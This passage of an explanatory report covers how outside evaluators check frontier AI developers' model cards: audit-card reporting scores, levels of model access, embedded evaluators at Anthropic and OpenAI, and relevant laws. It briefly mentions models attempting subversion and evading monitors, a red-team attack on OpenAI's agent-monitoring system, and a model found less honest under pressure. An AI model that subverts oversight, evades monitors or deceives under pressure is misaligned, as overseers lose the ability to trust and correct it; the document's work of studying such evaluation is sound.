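Other outsiders check the developer's reasoning without running new tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Even after taking into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The staff survey in the report, for instance, was too small and too coarsely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk.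 The conclusion could still be true, but readers who had seen only Anthropic's report would have had more confidence in it than METR did.

Outside evidence can also come late. METR published that review on May 8, a month after Anthropic announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

An independent test has the same scientific weaknesses as the developer's. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who led two of the studies of reporting described earlier, says results get noisier as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to several agents working together. Agreement between two teams is weak evidence if both used the same flawed scenario.

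### Audit cards

Readers need to know the context of an outside evaluation to judge it. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard way to report this context, either in a separate document or as part of a model card. They identified six kinds of context from 25 earlier papers and refined the list by interviewing ten experts. For each kind, they say evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

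The researchers then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how thoroughly they covered each item. Each item scored 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive.

| Kind of context | What it should cover | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluated | Their expertise and track record | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | The model or the whole system, the purpose, and what would make the findings out of date | 1.25 |
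| How they did it | The set-up, and why the test bears on the question | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What they could see and change, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How they were chosen and who paid | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how to report an error | 1.10 |

The 20 reports mostly explained what the evaluators did but not the conditions they worked under. None described access comprehensively, and 13 didn't cover it at all. Twelve gave some account of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background.

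Outside evaluators' reports scored only slightly higher than developers' reports. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and AISI averaged just under 1.0 across all the items, compared with about 0.8 for the thirteen from developers. Only three reports scored any points for integrity, and all three came from developers (one from Cohere and two from Google). Reports from those years usually didn't say how an outside evaluator was chosen and paid.

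The scores measure only reporting, so a team that said it had no outside review, and justified that, would get full marks for review. Reporting also varied within companies, and four Google documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. A company's name is therefore a poor guide to how well any one of its reports describes the testing.

### What deeper access adds

Access, the item that the reports covered second worst, greatly affects what an evaluator can find. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

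Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought included or the safeguards off. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. A model that gives the right answer a 45% probability and one that gives it 1% may both fail a question, and evaluators need the probabilities to see that the first was close. With white-box access, they can study all of the model's internal activity and fine-tune it, which helps reveal abilities that prompting misses.

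Evaluators who know which tests the developer ran and which safeguards it used can concentrate on what it overlooked. If they have enough time, they can also fix a faulty test and run it again. Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the longest assessments last over 20 business days. With more time, evaluators can also correct false alarms, so deeper access doesn't always make a model look more dangerous.

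Giving outside evaluators deeper access to a model creates risks for the developer. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model and study its classifiers learns how to get around them, and could leak or misuse that knowledge. Even the model's output probabilities can reveal details of its design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and records of who opened which file.

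For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR received existing internal documents without redactions, got written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on this private evidence, so readers could see which parts they had to take on trust.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of whole companies. At the first level, which they considered the best current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. Under the proposal, audit findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, for example after a new release. Several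 of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which do this kind of work and would benefit from more demand for it, so the recommendations should be examined closely but not dismissed.

### The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Negotiations were difficult, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets.

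Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced that METR had started. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

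OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims Apollo will examine: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A card's conduct tests leave these claims the most uncertain.

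The terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest of three tiers) | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR at Anthropic (highest tier) | Roughly that of an employee on the risk teams | No approval needed; Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

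Requiring the developer's approval to publish reviews can distort the public record even if every published review is accurate. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, of which seven are favourable, and the developer blocks two of the other three. The public would see seven favourable reviews out of eight, or 88% instead of 70%.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this weakens its conclusions, which helps readers judge how much to discount them. Similarly, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the four participating companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

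thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each team "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what the evaluation needs, which is less than an employee's access. The objection is sound on the wording. Whether the difference matters will depend on how often OpenAI turns down requests, so Apollo's reports should list the refusals.

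Payment is a separate problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of its first named embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet. Nonprofits can avoid this problem if they raise their own money. METR reported in August that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose which evaluators get access, so even an independently funded evaluator may worry about being invited back.

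Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That month, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

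The last worry is that outside teams are too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about a full audit, but a small team can still do valuable work on a narrow question. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents. They found several new vulnerabilities that no one could have discovered by reading a model card.

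### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to report but let them decide how to test. California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring a model card. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, and may do so in a model card. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must describe the redactions and justify them as far as they safely can.

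SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't specify any benchmark, sample size or control group, and a developer that used no outside evaluators would only have to disclose that. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming. It doesn't require uplift studies. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds detail and calls for independent outside evaluation in many cases. But signatories send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

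The code also requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the code doesn't say what any of these involves. They propose that the three meanings correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, each with a matching amount of information, but regulators aren't bound by this proposal.

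The six companies that signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but no law requires them to give that evaluator any particular access. A card can therefore meet every reporting requirement and still rely on weak tests.

### Whether cards will get worse

There are good reasons to expect model cards to get worse as models become more capable. A developer loses little by accurately describing a nearly harmless model, but an accurate card for a dangerous one might prompt a government to intervene or help a competitor take the lead. Developers are therefore more tempted to reassure readers when readers most need candour. Faster releases also leave less time for testing, which encourages developers to rely on tests of earlier checkpoints. And as companies guard their methods more closely, they keep more of the evidence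 secret.

AI may also write more of the cards. The risk of missing errors is greatest when its drafts read well enough to discourage checking but still contain mistakes. Staff will check every line while the drafts are poor, and checking will matter less if they become excellent.

Other forces could improve the cards. The same AI systems can repeat experiments and read far more transcripts than people can. Developers have more reason to get a card right when investors, regulators and rivals study it. Outside scrutiny is also increasing. METR's list of publications includes one review of an Anthropic risk report from 2025 and four such reviews from the first eleven months of 2026.

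So far, developers have reported more, but outsiders can't always check it. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first in a standard release to report how much the chain of thought helps a monitor, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have followed. Anthropic stated in the summary of its September card that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, giving the finding the prominence that Simula had found missing in June. But Anthropic also redacted key evidence behind METR's estimate of its research speed-up. The prediction about secrecy therefore looks stronger than the prediction that developers will report less.

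However, scrutiny can discourage disclosure. If a company that publishes a flawed card gets more criticism than one that publishes nothing, the safest course is to publish less, and outsiders would then know less about every company. Critics can reduce this risk by asking whether competitors have disclosed the same thing, as Simula did when it noted that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed comparable regressions and called the problem industry-wide. When a developer admits to a training mistake or a failed safeguard, a fair critic should judge the problem on its merits and also name the rivals that haven't said whether they had it too.
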